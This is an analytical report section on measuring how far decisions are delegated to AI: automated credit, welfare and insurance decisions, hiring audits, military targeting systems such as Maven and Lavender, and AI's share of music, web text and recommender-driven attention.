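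### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to the solely automated decisions it covers. It makes exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The article does not require organisations to publish how many such decisions they make, so it leads to complaints and court cases rather than statistics.

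In the case behind the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA's records contained the score but no decision, while the lender had made the decision but couldn't explain how the score was calculated. If each company could have relied on its own records, the woman would have had no one to challenge. The ruling closed this gap by treating a credit score as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

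To apply the ruling, an auditor has to find out how strongly lenders rely on a score, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions isn't enough to show this. A better test is to compare applicants just below a cut-off with those just above it. Suppose a bank's guidelines set the cut-off at 600, and its officers refuse 90% of the applicants who score from 595 to 599 but only 25% of those who score from 600 to 604. The two groups have nearly the same finances, so the jump must come mostly from the score. If there is no jump, the officers may be using their own judgement or following the score without a fixed threshold, and the auditor would have to read a sample of files to find out which.

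If ten banks use the same agency's scores, the auditor should count each refusal once, under the bank that issued it, and also record who supplied the score. Otherwise the banks could appear to be deciding independently when one company's model determines most of the decisions.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. A company that says this information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. *Record Sufficiency* notes that the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions.

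Britain has already loosened its rules, as the European Commission has proposed to do for Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of the article with rules that permit most automated decisions if people can contest them, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. A British company therefore has to consider how much its reviewers do, but it also has a reason to describe a cursory review as meaningful involvement.

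### What the case files revealed

In several well-known cases, people learned how a system worked only after someone obtained the files. Idaho used an automated formula to set care budgets for people on Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the state didn't disclose the system and cut some budgets by up to 35% without explanation. When recipients sued, officials called the formula a trade secret, but a federal court made the state hand it over and struck the system down in 2016. A register that relied on the state's own reporting could easily have missed this system.

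In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions used a model to flag possibly fraudulent claims for advance benefit payments. Officials made the final decision on each claim, so a register would have recorded human control, but the model determined whom they investigated. The department's own fairness analysis, released in 2024 after a freedom of information request, found that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A log of final decisions would not show the model's effect on who was investigated, so an auditor needs the cases a system passed over as well as those it selected.

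In the best-known insurance case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna used software to match treatments against a list of diagnoses it would pay for. When there was no match, a company doctor signed the refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and said the software was a simple tool that didn't use AI.

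In a register, Cigna's process would count as a human decision because a doctor signed every refusal. At 1.2 seconds per case, the doctors can't have read the files. When reviewers take longer, it is harder to establish how much they do, and doing so requires experiments. Whether the software counts as AI is less important here. If doctors wrote the list and approved every rule in it, the software was applying their policy, and the audit should examine how they wrote it. In either case, nobody considered the individual patient before the refusal took effect.

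### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Each employer judges whether its own tools qualify, and therefore whether it has to disclose anything.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The share of employers with an audit report, 5%, doesn't measure how many used hiring software. An employer with no report might use no such software, might use it and believe that the law doesn't apply, might have published an audit where applicants can't find it, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders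 can't tell these four cases apart, which is the problem the paper is named after. Publishing is also a risk for employers, because an audit that shows unequal results could help a rejected applicant sue.

The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

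The disclosures alone show only that between 5% and 100% of these employers use covered tools. Investigators could narrow that range by checking a sample of the 373 employers that published no audit. Suppose they had access to company records, picked 100 of the 373 at random, and found that 40 used a covered tool. That would suggest about 149 users among the 373. Adding the 18 employers that published audits would bring the total to 167, or 43% of all the employers. The published audits would still not show how many applicants the software rejected by itself, because they compare selection rates between groups, such as men and women. Investigators would need the employers' case logs to count those rejections.

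## Measuring how far military decisions are delegated

An auditor with access to an air force's records could see who proposed each target, who approved it and how long the review took. Armed forces keep these records secret, so outsiders have to rely on news reports, official rules and the few investigations that become public.

### From detection to attack

A strike usually takes five steps. Analysts or software notice something, such as a truck (detection), and propose it as a target (nomination). Planners compare it with other targets and decide whether, when and with which weapon to strike it (selection). A commander authorises the strike (approval), and a crew or a weapon carries it out (attack). AI can do any of these steps while people do the rest.

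*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how AI could do much of the work of planning an attack without firing any weapons. Analysts ask the system for targets, and it combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target, and the system proposes which aircraft and bomb to use. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risks, but they choose among options the system selected.

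A count of autonomous weapons would leave out systems that only recommend targets, even if commanders approve every recommendation. The 2012 US definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers only weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further human intervention.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 on the compound of the Islamic State's leader. During the raid, Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The commander decided to attack, but might never have considered it if the software had not detected the vehicle.

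### Four measures

Suppose an air force reviews 1,000 proposed targets in a month. Software first proposed 700 of them, and analysts first proposed the other 300. Reviewers reject 5% of the software's proposals and 15% of the analysts'. The air force strikes the remaining 920, and its patrolling drones attack another 80 targets that nobody approved individually.

| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
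|---|---|---|
| Share of targets first proposed by a machine | 72% (780 of 1,080) | Software may have moved an old human proposal to the top of the list |
| Rejection rate for machine proposals | 5% | Accurate software and careless reviewers both produce a low rate |
| Reviewer time per target | Median of 1 minute, mean of 7 | A few difficult cases can raise the mean |
| Share of engagements with no approval of the individual target | 8% (80 of 1,000) | Approving a long list all at once still counts as approval |

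A study of autonomous weapons would record only the 8% figure, even though machines first proposed 745 of the 1,000 targets that the air force struck, or about 75%.

The gap between the two rejection rates could mean that the software is more accurate than the analysts, that reviewers trust it too much, or that the analysts get the harder cases. To find out which, the air force would have to compare similar targets and check afterwards whether each was identified correctly in the file.

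The times in the table would result if reviewers spent ten hours on each of ten politically sensitive targets and one minute on each of the other 990. An air force that published only the mean could truthfully report seven minutes per target, although 99% of targets got one minute.

The last measure also needs a record of how much freedom people gave the weapon. An officer who lets drones attack any tank within one square kilometre for ten minutes has already made most of the targeting decision. Permission to attack any vehicle in a province for a week leaves far more of that decision to the drones, but the measure counts both cases the same way.

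### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has drawn attention to reviewer time. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that gathers intelligence and helps commanders act on it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes the first figure to the Washington Post.

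A day has 1,440 minutes. If N reviewers worked through all of them without a break, and one person reviewed each of 1,000 targets, then:

**maximum time per target = 1,440 × N ÷ 1,000 = 1.44 × N minutes**

| Reviewers (N) | One review per target | Three reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes per review |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes per review |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes | 96 minutes per review |

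Twelve-hour shifts would halve these times. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for review, but the article doesn't give a figure in minutes. We can't use the formula to check his claim without knowing the number of reviewers.

The number of approval layers is also unknown. Extra layers leave less time for each review if the same staff do every review, but they give reviewers more chances to catch an error.

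Preparation before the war matters even more. If reviewers had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets, they could have spent up to 7.2 × N minutes on each of the other 200 on the day. But early vetting can go out of date. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relays a CNN report that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway.

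Even with all these facts, the formula would give only the time available for review. Two hundred reviewers could have had almost five hours per target and used ten seconds. The maximum also changes with the pace of the war. Over the first month, the attackers struck an average of about 430 targets a day, which raises the maximum to 3.3 × N minutes. O'Connor reports that by July the American commander had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. With fewer strikes, the maximum rises whether or not reviewers become more careful.

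The phrase "with Maven's help" is also vague, because Maven might have found a target, ranked it, matched it with a missile or only displayed it on a map. The reports show that American forces used AI on a large scale, but not what share of the targeting decisions AI made.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on officials who know the Pentagon's unpublished findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed a playground, separate entrances and a wall between the school and the compound. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but the main targeting database still listed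 the site as military. The officials also blamed rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article says David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards and that relying on outdated imagery was common.

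Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer, states that Claude works with Maven but "does not directly create targets".

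Most of these accounts could be true together. People could have left an old entry in the database, Maven could have recommended it, and an officer could have approved it. The measure of who first proposed a target would then count this one as a human proposal, because people had classified the site as military years earlier, even though software would have helped turn the neglected entry into a strike. A useful log would therefore record who first entered a target and, separately, who or what moved it onto the strike list.

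We also don't know whether the strike would have happened without AI. O'Connor points out that no AI was involved in 1988 when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. Lewis cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

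Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI would now take part in more targeting decisions, so any measure of adoption would rise. People could have more control over what the military strikes if the software flags outdated entries for them to investigate, but less if they take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid.

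### Earlier reports from Gaza

In *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham relayed six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during Israel's war in Gaza. The officers said the military knew from a sample that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

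The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The officers were anonymous, and the military didn't publish records that could be used to check either account. The dispute is partly about what counts as identifying someone. A database that ranks people by suspicion can serve as a list of proposed targets if analysts rarely reject the top names. The rejection rate would help resolve the dispute, but it isn't public.

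The closest official figures came from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, in a 2023 interview with the news site Ynet. He said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system had produced 100 in a day, half of which the military attacked. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the other half, because a force can also leave a valid target alone for lack of time or aircraft.

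### Rules for weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and substantially updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, as Breaking Defense reported, but it does not require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the military must test the weapons, train the people who use them and provide controls that trained operators can readily understand.

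Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before deployment, unless it falls under an exemption. An outsider would learn very little from counting these reviews. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had ever been required to undergo one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. A law listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

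These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered what *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls a sweeping revision of the guardrails on military AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline for a new directive, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive extended to cover systems that recommend targets, with a named person accountable for each engagement and a careful human review of every AI-generated target.

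International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), they chose that word because some states objected to "negotiate". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, so the agreement left open whether the instrument will be binding. Because the talks are about weapons with little or no human oversight, even a binding treaty could leave out a system like Maven, as long as a person approves the strikes.

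### What outsiders can learn about secret decisions

Analysts have to use indirect evidence to judge how far a military has delegated decisions to AI, because no instrument can show from outside whether an officer studied a target or just clicked "approve". Inspectors checking nuclear treaties, by contrast, could measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, which inspectors told apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

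Staffing is the most useful of these proxies because it limits how much review is possible. If a force halves its targeting staff and doubles its strikes, the maximum staff time per target falls by three-quarters. But published job titles seldom show who reviews targets, and a reorganisation can be mistaken for delegation. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). This shows that the military expects to use more autonomous systems, but people may still approve every target.

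Procurement records are fairly reliable evidence that a military has adopted an AI system, but weak evidence of how far it delegates decisions to that system. Outsiders have known about Project Maven since at least 2018, when Google's withdrawal from it after protests was public. According to Shabibi, they learned of Maven's part in a 2019 strike only from a book published in 2026, and the number of American strikes it has aided is still classified.

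Doctrine shows what a military permits or expects, so removing a required human approval from it would be a serious warning sign. Doctrine is a less reliable guide to what a military actually does. American doctrine includes a check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that the check is optional and that it is unclear whether anyone did it before the strikes on Iran. One former official called it unthinkable to skip the check on the first day of a campaign.

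Investigations after a strike can reveal the most, because investigators can see the logs and question the people involved. The Minab inquiry was to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the inquiry was nearly finished, but the Pentagon hadn't released the findings by late November. Militaries also tend to investigate the strikes that went most visibly wrong, so investigators can learn how a particular review failed but not how often reviewers fail.

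Outsiders can also compare civilian harm before and after a force adopts AI. Shabibi did this for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. But the US government had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of the new rules.

A military could publish the four measures as yearly totals without identifying any target. If the totals were too sensitive to publish, it could give them to legislators in confidence, as the Pentagon must already do with its reasons for waiving a weapons review.

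## Measuring AI's share of what people read, hear and watch

Outsiders can study culture much more easily than military targeting, because anyone can collect millions of songs, articles and speeches. It is harder to find out who or what made each one and how many people paid attention to it.

Suppose a music service receives 100 new songs in a day, and AI made 50 of them. Subscribers play songs 1,000 times that day. AI-made songs account for 20 of those plays, and 600 plays start from a list that the service's software compiled. AI's share of new material is 50%, its share of attention is 2%, and the share of attention that a recommendation system directs is 60%. A journalist could cite the first or third figure to claim that AI dominates the service, or the second to claim that it hardly matters there.

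### Half the uploads, little of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer scans the music it receives for AI-generated tracks. In April 2026 it was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of uploads, up from 10,000 a day just over a year earlier (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). In July the share passed half for the first time (Belfiore, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, 2026). By October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and AI's share was above 50% on peak days (Wendel of Deezer, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). But AI tracks still received only 1% to 3% of streams, the same range as in April.

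Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, for example, bots playing a track so its uploader can collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, people's own listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Similarly, more than a third of the tracks Apple Music receives are fully AI-generated, but they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening to*.

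These figures don't show that listeners have rejected AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most subscribers come across them only by searching. To learn what listeners would choose, Deezer would have to recommend AI tracks to a random sample of subscribers. New songs also compete with decades of older ones. If songs from the past two years got 20% of all streams, and nearly all AI tracks were that recent, then AI's 1% to 3% of all streams would be 5% to 15% of streams of new music.

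Counting people instead of streams gives a much larger share. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October had at least one AI track in their playlists. Someone with one AI track among 500 would be counted. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who used streaming services thought they had no AI music in their playlists. These were two different groups, but if they were alike, at least 31% of listeners would have AI music in their playlists without believing they did.

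### Correcting an imperfect detector

All these numbers depend on software that guesses whether AI made something. The share it flags includes the AI works it catches and the human works it flags by mistake:

**flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)**

The detection rate is the fraction of AI works that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human works that it flags. Solving for the true share gives:

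**true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 articles and catches 90% of AI text. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the true AI share is 21.3%. If the rate is 5%, the true share is 17.6%, and people wrote about 41 of the 200 flagged articles. An analyst estimating a total can tolerate that many errors, but an editor who accused all 200 writers of using AI would be wrong about one in five of them.

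Developers usually measure false positives on a test set, which may differ greatly from the material an analyst wants to study. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) set a detector to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages from before 2022. Language models had written almost nothing on the web by then, so nearly every flag was a mistake. The detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), a study of more than 40,000 news articles, had a similar problem with broadcasters' websites, where some flagged items appeared to be templates for weather forecasts or subscription adverts.

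Low detection rates also make estimates unstable. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught 72% of the AI text in an English benchmark but only 36% in a benchmark of other languages. At a 36% detection rate, each extra percentage point of flagged pages adds almost three points to the estimated share. The AI text in the non-English benchmark came from models from around 2023. If newer models are harder to detect, AI's true share of non-English pages is higher than the estimate.

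Most music figures have no comparable set of old recordings behind them. SubmitHub, a platform for promoting songs, scanned more than a million tracks released in July 2026 and classed 23.2% as fully AI-generated and 15.3% as AI audio that people had modified. Simpson's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* adds that 31% of the artists whose music SubmitHub flagged this year denied using AI. If all of them were telling the truth, and the same proportion applied to the July releases, the combined AI share would fall from 38.5% to about 27%. Some artists presumably lied, so the right figure is probably between the two, unless the detector also missed many AI tracks.

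### Web pages, newspapers, press releases and papers

Researchers have measured AI's share of several kinds of writing. Visokay and colleagues combined two AI-text detectors and corrected for their errors. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran newspaper articles through Pangram, a commercial detector that two members of the team developed.

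Other researchers estimate AI's share of a whole collection from how often certain words appear, without classifying individual documents. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a set of press releases, the formula above gives an AI share of 25%. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined many words in this way in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* and in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that had become far more common than expected from earlier trends.

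| Material | Sample | Method | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 | Two detectors, corrected | 24% of pages contain AI-generated or AI-edited text |
| American newspapers, summer 2025 | 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers | Pangram, uncorrected | 9.1% of articles |
| Opinion pieces in three leading American papers, summer 2025 | Part of a set of 44,803 published since August 2022 | Pangram, uncorrected | 4.5% of articles |
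| Corporate press releases, late 2024 | 537,413 releases since 2022 | Word frequencies | Up to 24% of the text |
| United Nations press releases, late 2024 | 15,919 releases since 2019 | Word frequencies | Nearly 14% of the text |
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Part of a set of 1.1 million papers | Word frequencies | About 22% of sentences |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | 15 million abstracts since 2010 | Excess words | At least 13.5% of abstracts |

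We can't rank these kinds of writing by AI use, because the dates differ and some rows give a share of documents while others give a share of text. A web page with one AI-edited paragraph counts in full towards the 24%. The figures for press releases and papers are about two years old, and AI use has probably grown since.

AI text is most common on websites that are hard to reach by following links. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score for how often someone who clicked links at random would land on them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as those of small businesses. The most central sites have about 4% of pages but would receive 30% of the random visits. Weighting pages by these visits would lower AI's overall share from 24% to somewhere between roughly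 16% and 21%. Real readers don't click at random, so this weighting is only a rough guide to what people read.

Russell and colleagues found AI text in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and in 1.7% at larger ones. Because the larger newspapers have more readers, AI's share of what people read is probably smaller than its share of what newspapers publish.

AI's measured share also depends on the age of the material. Visokay and colleagues cite research by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English-language articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. AI's share of all web pages, however, rose by 8.1 percentage points a year. These findings are compatible because if AI text appears in half of new pages every year but only a quarter of existing ones, its overall share keeps rising as new pages accumulate.

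The evidence for political speech is thinner. Russell and colleagues flagged some opinion pieces by American senators and governors, which are a written form of political speech. They flagged only 0.7% of news articles in the same three papers. Independent tests put Pangram's false-positive rate at 0.08%, whereas a detector with a 1% rate could produce that many flags among the news articles even if humans had written them all. In 2025 the British MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues for opening speeches with "I rise to speak", an Americanism that ChatGPT favours. Such phrases are easy to count in parliamentary records, but an MP may have picked one up from other MPs rather than from ChatGPT.

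### Text with two authors

AI detectors respond to wording, but who chose the words often matters less than who chose the argument. Suppose one columnist works out an argument about a new tax, then gives AI detailed notes and has it write the sentences. Another asks AI what to argue, then rewrites every sentence. A detector would probably flag the first column and pass the second, although AI had more influence on the second column's argument.

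Detectors can also give very different results for text that mixes human and AI wording. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with language models, which had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. One detector flagged 94% of the texts and the other 34%. A study that switched detectors could therefore report a large change in AI use even if AI use had stayed the same.

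Adding a "mixed" category only partly solves this. Of the newspaper articles in the study by Russell and colleagues, 5.2% were AI-generated and 3.9% were mixed, but the researchers could not tell what AI had contributed to the mixed ones. *Echoes of Automation* scored individual sentences in opinion articles and found that those near the start were the most likely to be AI-generated and those in the final fifth the least likely. This may mean that writers use AI to get started and write the conclusions themselves, or that AI text is harder to detect in conclusions.

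In July 2026 the music industry introduced two labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", according to ARIA (2026), the Australian recording industry's association. Apple has its own optional disclosure tags, according to TechRadar's *Every label in the world is delivering AI*. "AI-Assisted" could cover both a song whose singer used AI to remove background noise and one whose melody and lyrics came from AI. A broad label might be enough for listeners, but an indicator of AI's influence would need to record separately who chose the subject, who supplied the main ideas, who produced the words or sounds, and who could reject the result.

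AI can influence what people write even when they have final approval of the text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side, though they could ignore every suggestion. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it.

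### What recommendation systems direct

Software can also influence culture without making anything, by choosing which works people see. Companies have occasionally disclosed the size of this influence. In 2018 YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that recommendations drove more than 70% of the time people spent watching. Two Netflix executives, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company's recommender influenced the choice for about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest.

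Both figures are old, and it isn't obvious what they measure. Someone who opens Netflix to watch the next episode of a series and finds it at the top of the screen has used a recommendation but would have watched the episode anyway. If 70 of every 100 hours start from a recommendation, but people would have found the same videos themselves for 40 of those hours, the system changed what they watched for only 30. A platform could measure this effect by withholding recommendations from a random group of users for a week.

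Outside researchers can study parts of this question with data that users donate. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used donated viewing histories and could link 30% to 50% of the first thousand recommended videos to interests users had shown by liking or watching similar videos, or by following accounts. TikTok chose nearly everything in the feed, but it based those choices partly on users' behaviour.

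In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of recommendations from the effect of users' own choices. They had bots watch the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them as that user. Some bots then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed only the recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than those that kept copying the user, especially when that user was very partisan. Counting the hours of viewing that start from recommendations would not show this effect.

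### When the ranking changes

Experiments provide the clearest evidence that rankings influence culture. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided participants into separate groups, each with its own download counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. Sorting the songs by popularity, which involved no AI, widened the gap between the biggest hits and the rest. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the ranking strongly affected how the other songs did.

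Results for political beliefs vary. In the three months around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms but did not become measurably more or less polarised.

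In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead changed the ranking of hostile political posts, using a browser extension that moved them up or down the feeds of the 1,256 X users who installed it. After ten days, users' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change for one person, but it roughly equals three years of change in the American population.

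*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why the Facebook study found so little. Over seven weeks in 2023, users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but users who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was gone. Guess and colleagues only tested removing a ranking that their participants had used for years, so they could have missed an earlier effect that persisted.

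All these studies of social media changed the feeds of a small part of a platform's users. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, people who make videos and write posts would adapt to it, and users would hear about the promoted material from friends. Experiments on individuals leave out both effects, so a ranking system could influence a whole culture considerably more than their results show.

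A platform's recommendation software may only be applying a policy that people chose, such as Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from recommendations. To show that influence had passed from people to software, researchers would need evidence that the platform's staff could no longer predict or change what the software promoted.

### Ideas that start with AI

AI could make most new songs and articles using people's ideas, or make very few and still supply the ideas that everyone else repeats. To detect the second case, researchers would have to find ideas that first appeared in AI output and follow how they spread, including among people who never used AI.

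Researchers have been able to measure AI's influence on what people do and say in a few areas with unusually good records. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go from 1950 to 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AI began to beat the best players in 2016, and players also began making more moves that nobody had made before. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 740,000 hours of talks and podcasts. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech soon after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from AI-written scripts,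 so the change in unscripted podcasts is better evidence that people had adopted the words themselves.

Neither case looks like disempowerment. Go players studied AI's moves because they wanted to win, and could ignore the moves that didn't help. A more worrying sign would be an idea that AI systems kept spreading among themselves even though most people who encountered it disliked it. An idea could already spread this way through web text, which is a major source of training data. As AI's share of that text grows, new models learn more of their style and content from older ones.

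Researchers could take 1,000 claims or phrases that recently reached a million readers, look for the earliest appearance of each one, and record whether people or software passed it on at every step. Finding the earliest appearance is hard because most AI output is private. If someone reads an argument in a chatbot's answer and posts it online, the post looks like the origin. AI companies could check whether their products had produced the argument earlier, but even then the model may have taken it from an obscure human author.

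*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four measures: people's share of widely consumed works, weighted by attention; people's share of decisions about what to distribute; the share of people's cultural interaction that is with other people; and the diversity of AI's output. A change in the index may not show which of the four has changed.

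There are almost no regular statistics on AI's share of what people read, hear and watch. Deezer and Apple publish AI's approximate share of listening on their own services, but there appear to be no equivalent series for reading or viewing across a country. There also appear to be no regular statistics on how much ranking systems change what people choose, or on where widely shared ideas begin.

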